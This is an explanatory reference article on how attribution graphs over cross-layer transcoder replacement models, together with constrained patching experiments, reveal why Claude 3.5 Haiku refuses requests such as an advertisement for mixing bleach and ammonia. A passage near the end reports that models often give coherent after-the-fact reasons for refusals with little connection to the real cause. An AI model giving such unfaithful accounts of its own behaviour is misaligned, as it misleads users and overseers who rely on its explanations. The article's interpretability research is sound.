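# What attribution graphs over replacement models show about refusal in the original model

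## How a replacement model is built and what its attribution graph describes

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps by which a language model arrives at one particular word of its output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presented the technique in its current form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and evaluates it mostly on a small research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in October 2024. Its case studies include arithmetic, rhyming couplets and refusal, in which a chat model declines a request that it has learned to treat as harmful. Another case study examines a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal.

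This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computation inside a trained network in human terms. The graphs depict a *replacement model* rather than Haiku itself. The replacement model is a version of Haiku in which more readable parts stand in for some of the original components. (Both papers call Haiku itself the "underlying model", which means the same as "original model".) A claim that certain features cause a refusal is therefore first a claim about the replacement model, and how far it also holds for Haiku depends on how researchers build the replacement.

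### Layers, neurons and transcoders

Haiku is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. At each token position it carries a long vector, the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers pass each position's residual stream separately through many simple units called neurons and add the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

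Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated subjects. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

A transcoder is a separately trained network that gets around this. It takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but it uses a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Having so many features makes each one less likely to represent several concepts. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders with 163,840 features for each MLP layer of the open Qwen-3 models. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the output tokens it directly promotes.

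Feature labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, where they could plot every feature's activity over all 10,000 possible sums. The plots showed that they had misread several features from text examples alone. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to a 6 and a 9 in the final digits of the two numbers. They expected labels to be less reliable for refusal, where dozens of similar features differ only slightly and no such plot exists.

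Sparse autoencoders, an older and more common tool, also produce features, but they reconstruct activations from those same activations. An MLP layer may still lie between two such features, and because its neurons are nonlinear, no fixed number then describes how strongly one feature acts on the other. A transcoder replaces the MLP computation, so the effect no longer has to pass through those neurons. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used this property in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* to trace effects between features without approximation.

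### The cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's variant is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The feature activations at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder, a matrix with one row for each feature. JumpReLU compares each result with a threshold, passes it on unchanged if it is larger, and outputs zero otherwise. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ then adds up what the features of layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers write there:

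$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrices $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ hold, for each feature, the vector it writes at each layer.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes activity:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

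Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants chosen by the researchers. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so strengthening an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty, and the total is close to a fixed amount per active feature. The two losses conflict, since more active features improve the CLT's reconstruction but increase the penalty and make the CLT harder to interpret.

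Neither loss rewards the CLT for computing the MLP outputs the way the original model does, and the cross-layer design makes it easy for the CLT to compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an analogy prompt about capitals. With one transcoder per layer, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1. Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, and in two graphs of a single capital-analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with one transcoder per layer and 2.3 with the CLT. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, with Denmark features reinforcing it, the short path misdescribes that computation.

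### From replacement model to local replacement model

Researchers build the replacement model by running the original with each MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Attention layers work as usual. This is a severe test of the CLT because a poor reconstruction in an early layer distorts the input to every later one. The CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, and it soon receives activations unlike any in its training.

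Ameisen and colleagues counted how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. Their best result, the often-quoted 50%, came from the largest CLT for their 18-layer research model, not from Haiku. The test prompts were short passages from a public dataset of ordinary text, and the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to leave out trivial ones. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that such a test covers only short sequences from the CLT's own training data and leaves performance on unfamiliar or adversarial input largely unexamined. Jailbreaks are adversarial input, so the objection applies to them. Agreement also depends heavily on the choice of model and prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement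 version of the smallest Qwen-3 model on its own task prompts. The two percentages are therefore not comparable, and neither is a general rate for the method.

A replacement model that predicts a different word from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's predictions. So for each prompt they study, the researchers make three changes to the replacement model to build a *local replacement model*.

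They first run the original model on the prompt and record everything. Then they freeze the attention patterns, which are the numbers that fix how much each position draws from each earlier position, at the recorded values. They do the same with the normalization denominators, by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Finally, at every layer and token position they add an error term,

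$$\epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

which is whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. Reconstruction plus error equals the true MLP output, so every activation and every logit now agrees exactly with the original. The agreement holds for this prompt only, because another prompt has other attention patterns and other errors.

Freezing attention patterns and normalization makes the mathematics tractable because the only nonlinearity left between features is each feature's own threshold. The resulting graph shows what information an attention layer carries from one position to another, but not why the layer attends to that position. If a dangerous word in a request works mainly by changing where the model attends, the graph will miss that. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain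 attention patterns through features and add them to the graphs, which the March 2025 graphs lack.

### Nodes, edges and a worked example

The attribution graph maps the local replacement model for one prompt and, usually, one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Error nodes influence later nodes but have no incoming edges, because they are only remainders. What they represent is unknown. Features that are inactive on the prompt do not appear by default, so the graph can miss part of the explanation when a behaviour may depend on one feature having silenced another.

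An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source times a linear weight. To get the linear weight, one takes the vectors that the source writes at the layers before the target, carries them forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers, and measures how far they point in the direction that the target's encoder reads:

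$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

In this formula, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and the matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ maps the source's output at layer $\ell$ to the target's input at layer $\ell_t$. For a token or error node, the token's embedding or the error vector replaces the product of activation and decoder vector. The edge includes only the source's direct effect on the target. An effect through a third feature appears as a path of two edges.

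Because everything between the nodes is linear, the contributions simply add. The target's input before its threshold, $h_t$, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

An invented case shows what this means for refusal. Suppose a user asks a chat model for help in forging a prescription, and that at the start of the reply a feature is active which researchers have labelled "harmful request". Its threshold is 3.5, and it has these incoming edges:

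| Source node | Activation | Linear weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "forged documents" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature "asks for instructions" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Feature "routine office paperwork" | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Token "forge" | | | 0.4 |
| Error node at an early layer | | | 1.5 |
| Error node at a middle layer | | | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | | | **5.0** |

The sum of 5.0 exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active at 5.0. The first four rows contribute 3.0, and the error nodes contribute the other 2.0. A researcher could truthfully report that "forged documents" is the largest single input to "harmful request", but the named inputs alone would not have activated the feature. In this example, the graph shows which concepts contributed the 3.0 but gives only the size of the error nodes' contribution.

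### Pruning, supernodes and two scores

Real graphs are far larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output. They replace each edge by its absolute value and rescale so that every node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

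contains the total strength of all paths between any two nodes, whether they have one step or many. By default the pruning step keeps the most influential nodes that together make up 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that make up 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The authors call the thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to get graphs that a person can take in. For one acronym prompt the default left 55 nodes, where a threshold of 95% would have left 236. Taking absolute values also means that a feature which pushes against the output can rank as high as one which pushes for it.

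The remaining features still include many near-duplicates. On a prompt containing the word "Digital", three features responded to different spellings and uses of that word, and all three fed the same later nodes. Researchers group such features into a supernode, which they treat as one unit. They do this by hand, based on what each feature seems to do on the prompt, because none of the automatic methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed. For the Haiku studies, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before running any perturbations, which are experiments that change features inside the original model. This order at least rules out choosing the groups to fit the results.

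The simplified diagrams of the published cases consist of supernodes and show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that they leave out components they find necessary but uninteresting, and that they did not measure how much of the behaviour the selected components would explain by themselves. So a diagram of a refusal with four or five boxes and no error nodes does not show that error nodes played a small role.

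Two scores measure that part for the whole graph, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. *Completeness* is the fraction of each node's incoming edges that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. *Replacement* is the fraction of all paths from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, that run entirely through features. Replacement is stricter because a single error node disqualifies the whole path.

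In the invented example, the absolute values of the edges add up to 6.2, of which error nodes contribute 2.0. The "harmful request" feature therefore gets about 68% of its input from nodes with a meaning. Suppose that each of the three features feeding it gets 70% of its own input from tokens and 30% from error nodes. All four features would then count toward completeness at around 0.7, but only 49% of the influence on "harmful request" could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The token "forge" contributes 6% directly, and the three features contribute 43%, which is 70% of their 61% share. The gap between the two scores grows with longer chains.

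Measured scores show the same gap. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from the largest CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With one transcoder per layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. This difference in replacement is much of the reason for using the cross-layer design. Higher scores have since been reported for small open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the same names are also used for different quantities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, computes both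 scores on a simplified graph and counts only features that belong to a group as explained.

### How well the Haiku transcoder fits

Anthropic trained CLTs of several sizes for both of its models, and the larger ones reconstructed the MLP outputs better. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error, which is roughly the share of the MLP outputs that it fails to reproduce, is about 11.5% averaged over layers. The largest for Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues used for their case studies, has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Graphs of Haiku therefore start from a worse fit than the graphs on which Ameisen and colleagues ran most of their measurements, even though the Haiku CLT uses more features per token.

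The two models also differ in their training. The 18-layer model was only pretrained to continue ordinary text and never finetuned into an assistant that declines requests, so the 50% match and the scores for the telephone prompt come from a model without trained refusals. Haiku's CLT was trained on a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data, so its features could have learned to cover the dialogue in which refusals occur. The average error of 21.7% doesn't show how well they cover any particular refusal, because the error terms could still contain nearly everything of interest on some prompts.

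Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the number is hard to pin down, that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate covers prompts of all kinds, so it does not give a success rate for refusals. Because the published refusal cases are a selected sample, they can show that a mechanism exists in some contexts more easily than they can show that it is typical.

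### Why an exact match proves nothing about mechanism

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of Haiku on the prompt it was built for. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. If none of the CLT's features fired, its reconstruction would be zero at each layer, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact. The graph would then contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs. Good features make the error terms smaller and the graph more readable.

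A difference between the two models can show up only when something changes. In the invented example, switching off "forged documents" without intervening on any other node lowers the input to "harmful request" from 5.0 to 3.0. That is below the threshold, so the feature turns off in the local replacement model. This result assumes that the error nodes still contribute 2.0. In the original model, neurons produce that part of the input, and they may react to the change. Their contribution could rise and keep the feature active, or it could vanish too. Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how closely the two models' responses to such changes match, and they state that nothing in the construction ensures it. Only experiments on Haiku itself can therefore begin to show whether it refuses a request for the reasons shown in its graph.

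## What a perturbation of the original model can confirm

A feature such as "harmful request" exists only in the transcoder, so researchers can't switch it off in Haiku directly. But the transcoder specifies which vectors the feature contributes to Haiku's MLP outputs. Researchers can change those vectors, insert the altered MLP outputs into Haiku, and let Haiku's own neurons process the result. If the attribution graph describes Haiku correctly, later features and the output should change as the graph predicts.

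### Constrained patching, step by step

Lindsey and colleagues ran their experiments on Haiku with a method called constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues describe. Researchers first run the original model on the prompt, record its MLP outputs and attention patterns, and use the transcoder's encoder to calculate how active each feature is. Then they make three choices:

- a set of features $S$, usually a supernode,
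- a multiplier $M$ for their activations, where 0 removes the features, −1 reverses them and 2 doubles them,
- an intervention layer $L$, the last layer at which they impose the change.

For each layer $\ell$ up to $L$, they calculate a new MLP output:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\sum_{i \in S} a_i\, d_i^{\,\ell}$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded MLP output, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the feature writes at layer $\ell$. The rest of the MLP output keeps its recorded value, including the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

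The researchers then run the original model again. They hold the MLP outputs at the new values up to layer $L$ and let the model's own MLP layers compute the outputs from layer $L+1$ on. Attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout. The researchers compare the output probabilities with those of the first run, and they apply the transcoder's encoder to the new activations to measure how active the later features are. The diagrams of the Haiku cases show these feature activations as percentages of their original values.

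The change has to cover several layers because cross-layer features write to several, and changing only one would test a fraction of an edge in the graph. But adding or subtracting the feature's vector at every layer during an ordinary run of the model risks counting its effect twice. Suppose the transcoder assigns one unit of output to a feature at layer 4 and another at layer 5. In the original model, the neurons at layer 5 may produce their unit only in response to the one from layer 4. If a researcher subtracts the unit at layer 4, layer 5 then loses its unit too. Subtracting it there as well leaves −1 where there should be 0, and over many layers the error can become large. Constrained patching avoids this because it calculates all the new outputs from the first run and overwrites what the neurons would have produced.

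Iterative patching is an alternative that lets the change spread within the chosen range of layers. After changing one feature, researchers recalculate the features that read from the affected layers, then the features that read from those, and so on. At the end of the range, they insert the resulting residual stream into the original model. This procedure includes knock-on effects, which reach their target through at least one intermediate feature. But inside the range the transcoder calculates these effects, so they aren't evidence about the original model. The repeated encoding and decoding also lets errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking graphs. Later experiments may use iterative patching instead, because *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free software library for drawing and testing graphs of open models,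 uses it by default.

### Which effects the method forces

The invented request for a forged prescription shows how much a constrained patch can test. Suppose that the original model has 18 layers and that the graph contains this chain:

- A, the feature "forged documents" at layer 3, excites B.
- B, the feature "harmful request" at layer 8, excites C.
- C, a feature "decline the request" at layer 14, raises the probability of a first word that begins a refusal.

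In this simplified example, A affects C and the output only through this chain. As before, A contributes 2.0 to B's input of 5.0, and B has a threshold of 3.5.

A researcher reverses A, with $M = -1$ and $L = 8$. A now contributes −2.0, B's input falls to 1.0, and B turns off. (The arithmetic ignores small changes in normalization.) This result doesn't confirm the edge from A to B, because the researcher fixed every MLP output that B reads. B had to turn off, whatever the original model's neurons would have done. The neurons behind the error nodes, which supply another 2.0 of B's input, could not react. Ameisen and colleagues write that one gets the effect on B "for free". They call direct effects between features nearly forced as long as attention is frozen, and guaranteed when the intervention layer is the target feature's layer.

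The effect on C is different. In the replacement model, B writes the vectors that C reads. The original model has no B, so its neurons in layers 9 to 13 have to write them, and this experiment lets those neurons respond to the perturbation. If they depend on the information that B represents, C's activation will fall. If they get the information about harm in some other way, C may stay as active as before, in which case the graph is wrong about the original model. The same holds for the output.

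The choice of intervention layer decides which parts of the chain are open to test:

| Intervention layer | B (layer 8) | C (layer 14) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Largely forced, though the neurons in layers 6 and 7 can react | Tested | Tested |
| 8 | Forced | Tested | Tested |
| 14 | Forced | Unchanged, because the patch overwrites B's influence | Only layers 15 to 18 can react |
| 18 | Forced | Unchanged | Only A's direct effect, which is zero in this example |

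Ameisen and colleagues describe this pattern for an acronym prompt that their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". According to the graph, the features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond, such as "say _A" and "say DAG". As the intervention layer moves up, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" on the output should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink. They attribute the shrinking to the patch, which stops the later features from responding once it covers their layers.

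Lindsey and colleagues give the same caution about their experiments on Haiku. Effects before the intervention layer agree with the graph trivially, because the intervention forces them. Later effects can disagree with the graph, either because mechanisms it missed overwhelm a direct effect or because an indirect effect in the graph doesn't exist in Haiku. A reader of a published diagram therefore needs to know the intervention layer and the layers of the affected features. But a supernode's features can lie on both sides of the intervention layer, in which case a single percentage mixes forced and tested effects.

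### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence for a claim about refusal can be sorted into five kinds. This classification is this reference's own and does not come from the Anthropic papers.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A path in the graph | The local replacement model takes these steps on this prompt | Whether the original model takes them |
| A direct effect | The perturbed features write in a direction that the target feature reads | How the original model's neurons respond, since the method largely forces the result |
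| A knock-on effect | The original model's own layers pass the change on to a later feature | Whether they pass it on through the intermediate feature in the graph |
| A changed output | What the features write matters for what the original model produces | Which route the effect took, and whether it matters as much at normal strength |
| A prediction about new prompts, confirmed from behaviour alone | The claim holds for more than one prompt and without any intervention | Whether a different mechanism would lead to the same behaviour |

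Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as their most important evidence, because they are simple to interpret and free of the method's artifacts. Researchers can observe the model's next word without the transcoder, but they measure a later feature such as "decline the request" with the transcoder's encoder. If that feature is mislabeled, the result is misleading even when the knock-on effect is real.

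A perturbation is stronger evidence when it changes the output to a specific alternative than when it changes the output in some other way. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2, an open model with two billion parameters. Its most likely answer was "Austin" at 44% before the intervention, and afterwards "Sacramento" had 30% and "Austin" 9%. Random damage would be unlikely to produce California's capital, so the features very probably represent the state and affect the choice of capital.

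Even this result does not confirm the whole path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The intervention begins at Texas, and the original model could carry the change from there to the output through steps that are not in the graph. Testing the link from Dallas to Texas requires a separate experiment. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while the "say a capital" features remained largely unaffected. Whether this is strong evidence for the link depends on how much of the weakening the patch itself forced.

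Such a specific result is harder to get for refusals. A model may stop refusing because it no longer treats the request as harmful, or because the intervention has disrupted its handling of the conversation. Either could lower the probability of the first word of a refusal. That word can also be ambiguous, since an answer beginning with "I" may go on to decline or to help. These cases are easier to tell apart if the model keeps writing while the intervention continues. Hanna and colleagues did this with a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, setting the "Spanish" features to −2 times their usual activation while Gemma-2 generated text. The model continued in English and still wrote about basketball. For a refusal, the corresponding result would be a coherent answer to the request.

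A researcher can test a graph's predictions about new prompts without access to the model's internals. In the invented example, the graph implies that rewording the request so that "forged documents" stays inactive should make refusal less likely, provided that nothing else activates "harmful request". The researcher can try many rewordings and read the replies. The model runs with its normal activations and attention in these tests, which is not possible in a perturbation experiment. However, less frequent refusal would be only weak evidence for the mechanism in the graph, because it would also fit any other account in which the original wording matters. Hanna and colleagues noted in November 2025 that these graphs had been used in case studies of refusals and jailbreaks, but not in a systematic study.

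A failed perturbation can also be ambiguous. If the model still refuses after a researcher suppresses "forged documents", the feature may have had no role, or another path may have been enough to produce the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues add that components that were inactive at first could correct for the change, so they do not require a mechanism to be necessary for the output. This is reasonable when several mechanisms work in parallel, but it makes a graph harder to refute. A graph is easier to refute if it predicts which perturbations should have no effect. In the factual prompt about Michael Jordan, the graph for the 18-layer model shows two parallel paths, one for the player and one for the word "sport". Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the answer "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the other group, as the graph predicted.

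### Strength, layers and groups

The experiments often use multipliers far outside the normal range. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so researchers reverse it or push it further. In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect, and they needed −5 for a clear one. For the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues used −4 for "Texas" and 10 for "California". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses defaults of −2 for suppression and 20 for amplification. Suppression is more drastic than its multipliers suggest, because the change is proportional to $M-1$. A multiplier of −4 therefore moves the activations five times as far as removing the feature would.

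Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph but that the experiments capture the mechanism incompletely. There is good reason to think so, because a constrained patch leaves out everything a feature writes after the intervention layer. The chosen features may also be only some of those that carry a concept, and error terms may carry more of it. For example, the "say _A" group contained a single feature, while "say D_" contained six.

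But the effects at normal strength would also be weak if the features were unimportant. Even then, a very strong perturbation could change the output by driving the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use. Results at several strengths would help distinguish these possibilities. If refusal becomes steadily less likely as the multiplier falls from 1 to 0, the features probably matter in normal operation. An effect that appears only at a multiplier of −5 is much weaker evidence that they do.

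For each supernode in the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues tried intervening on different ranges of layers and reported the one that suppressed the output most, as they acknowledge they typically do. Some choice is unavoidable, because features write to different layers and no single range suits them all. But the largest of many results overstates the typical effect and can make an unimportant group of features look important. It would be better to choose the layers in advance, for a stated reason. Hanna and colleagues used layers 16 to 21 for the Dallas prompt because this range was late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. Showing the result for every layer would also be informative, since the graph predicts at which layers the effect should fade.

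Researchers usually perturb whole supernodes because a single feature often contributes only part of a step. If ten features have nearly the same role, removing one can have little visible effect because the other nine still fill that role. But perturbing a supernode tests the group, not the edges between its members. The result would look the same if one feature were responsible for the entire effect. Choosing the groups before the experiment, as Lindsey and colleagues did, does not show that all the members belong together.

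Most checks also test only whether a change goes in the right direction. In the invented example, a graph might predict that "decline the request" falls to 30% of its original activation. A fall to 90% would count as a success, even though it would mean most of the feature's activity comes from elsewhere. Many wrong graphs would pass this test. Ameisen and colleagues agree that this kind of validation is "very coarse", and that in principle their graphs predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature.

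Perturbation results can fit a graph in general but not in detail, as two experiments on addition show. Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6, it answered 98. They point out that 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments support the claim that these features handle the final digit, but not the more detailed explanation that the model uses the remaining digit twice.

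### Frozen or free attention

Constrained patching holds attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so it directly tests the effects shown in the graph. But it doesn't show how the model would respond in a normal run, because changing features would usually also change where later positions attend. With attention fixed, a feature that works mainly by directing attention will seem to have little effect.

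Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets. They found features that become active near the end of the second line and make the model attend back to the end of the first, where it picks up the rhyme. An experiment with frozen attention could not have found this effect. Ameisen and colleagues found three features in Haiku that respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer, although the ordinary graph does not show how they influence it.

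Letting attention change restores such effects but makes the result harder to interpret. If suppressing "forged documents" then stops a refusal, the cause may be a shift in attention that the graph leaves out. Running the experiment once with attention frozen and once with it free to change would separate the two routes. If the refusal disappears both times, the route through frozen attention is enough to stop it, but if it disappears only when attention can change, the features matter and the graph does not show why.

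### Controls that would strengthen a test

A perturbation of "harmful request" features is more convincing if an equally large perturbation of other features leaves the refusal intact. Hanna and Ameisen included this kind of control in another experiment on Qwen-3. They asked why a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", and found that features for the planned word "accountant" were already active at that point. Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely where the sentence required "an". Raising them to five times their normal activation made it much more likely where the model had failed. For each example, they then perturbed the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Removing the random features occasionally hurt performance, but amplifying them did not improve it.

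Random features may still differ from the chosen ones in ways that could affect the result. For example, most of them might lie in early layers while the chosen ones lie in late layers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* specifies a stricter control, in which the random set has the same number of features in each layer as the chosen set and includes none from any labelled group. The random features might still write much smaller vectors. For a refusal, an even stricter control would also match the total size of the change and use features that are active in the same conversation but unrelated to harm.

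Intervening at other token positions can also serve as a control. In their study of rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's features for "rabbit", the final word of the second line, were active at the line break before that line. They suppressed these features and activated a feature for "green" at different tokens, one at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. If a strong intervention worked by general disruption, we would expect it to have some effect at other tokens too.

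Researchers can also test a claim in both directions, by removing features where the behaviour occurs and adding them where it is missing. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) did this for hesitation in a reasoning model, such as writing "Wait". Attribution graphs had suggested that hesitation depends on two groups of features, one that promotes hesitation words and one that is active at fixed positions in the prompt. Adding both groups lengthened the responses and made "Wait" more frequent, and the effect was much larger than for either group alone. Random features had much smaller effects. However, the researchers made these changes inside the transcoder adapter, which was itself part of the model they ran, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the target model that the adapter approximates. For refusal, the equivalent test would add "harmful request" features to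 a harmless prompt in Haiku itself and check whether it declines.

None of these controls shows which route an effect takes. The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, or they might first activate other features that promote an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by perturbing the "accountant" features again while holding the model's other features fixed, which blocks every indirect effect. Removing the features now did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped, so much of the original effect must have passed through intermediate features. A similar experiment could test a refusal path. Researchers would suppress "harmful request" while holding only the "decline the request" features at their recorded activations. If Haiku then refused as usual, but stopped refusing when those features were free to change, the effect would very likely run through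 them, as it does in the graph.

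## Refusing to advertise a dangerous mix of cleaning products

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or for cleaning with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both. Mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues use this request as an example of a refusal that needs a simple inference. Neither product is suspicious by itself, and nothing in the wording suggests bad intent, so a model that reacted only to alarming words would write the advertisement.

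A refusal that mentions toxic gas would not show that the danger caused it. In a discussion of *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a post about the open model Gemma-2-2b, the interpretability researcher Andy Arditi agrees that models tend to give coherent reasons for a refusal after the fact, often with little connection to the real cause. He thought the stated reasons in that post's experiments did match the features that the researchers had steered. For Haiku, evidence about the cause has to come from the graph and the ablations, which are perturbations meant to turn off a group of features.

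### Why the graph starts from "I"

An attribution graph explains one output token, but a refusal runs to several sentences. Anthropic finetuned Claude to open its refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "I", which they call a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. The choice seems reasonable for this prompt. An advertisement would rarely begin with "I", so most features that raise the score of "I" probably promote refusal.

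Still, the graph explains why "I" got a high score, but not why it beat the alternatives. A feature that lowers the score of a likely headline also makes refusal more likely, and a graph traced from "I" alone would miss it. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, traces from up to ten candidate tokens at once, with a target of covering 95% of the model's probability. Tracing the refusal graph from both "I" and the most likely first word of an advertisement would come closer to explaining why the model chose one over the other.

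The proxy also misses refusals that come later in a reply. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested how small open models respond to biology prompts, and the refusal rates of its two Gemma models dropped to zero under a cap of 80 tokens. This suggests that what the study counted as a refusal often came well after the first word. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, merges the graphs of individual tokens into one graph for the whole response. The merged graphs cover more of the reply, but the study describes them as showing which concepts recur, not what causes the response. Haiku immediately declines to write the advertisement, so the first token is probably the better place to look in that case.

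### From two products to a refusal

The main path in the graph has these steps:

"bleach" and "ammonia" → dangers of mixing them → harmful request → assistant should refuse → say "I" in a refusal → "I"

The refusal chain begins with features for the key words of the prompt, including "clean". They feed a group of features that respond to the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, or related household products such as vinegar. This group excites the harmful-request features, which respond to many kinds of harmful user requests. The last two groups represent the refusal itself and its usual first word. Lindsey and colleagues note that the boundaries between the groups are fuzzy.

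Two more groups of features in the graph matter for the experiments. The "Human" and "Assistant" features represent that a user has made a request and that the assistant should respond. The second group represents an assistant warning a user. In the graph, the assistant persona and the refusal context inhibit these warning features. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that finetuning pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that it now suppresses a warning that would have been appropriate.

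The graph explains less than it seems to about how the model gets from the two products to the danger, which is the interesting step in this case. "Bleach" and "ammonia" are at different positions in the prompt, so an attention layer has to combine the information from them. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that both words contribute to the danger features but not why the model relates one word to the other.

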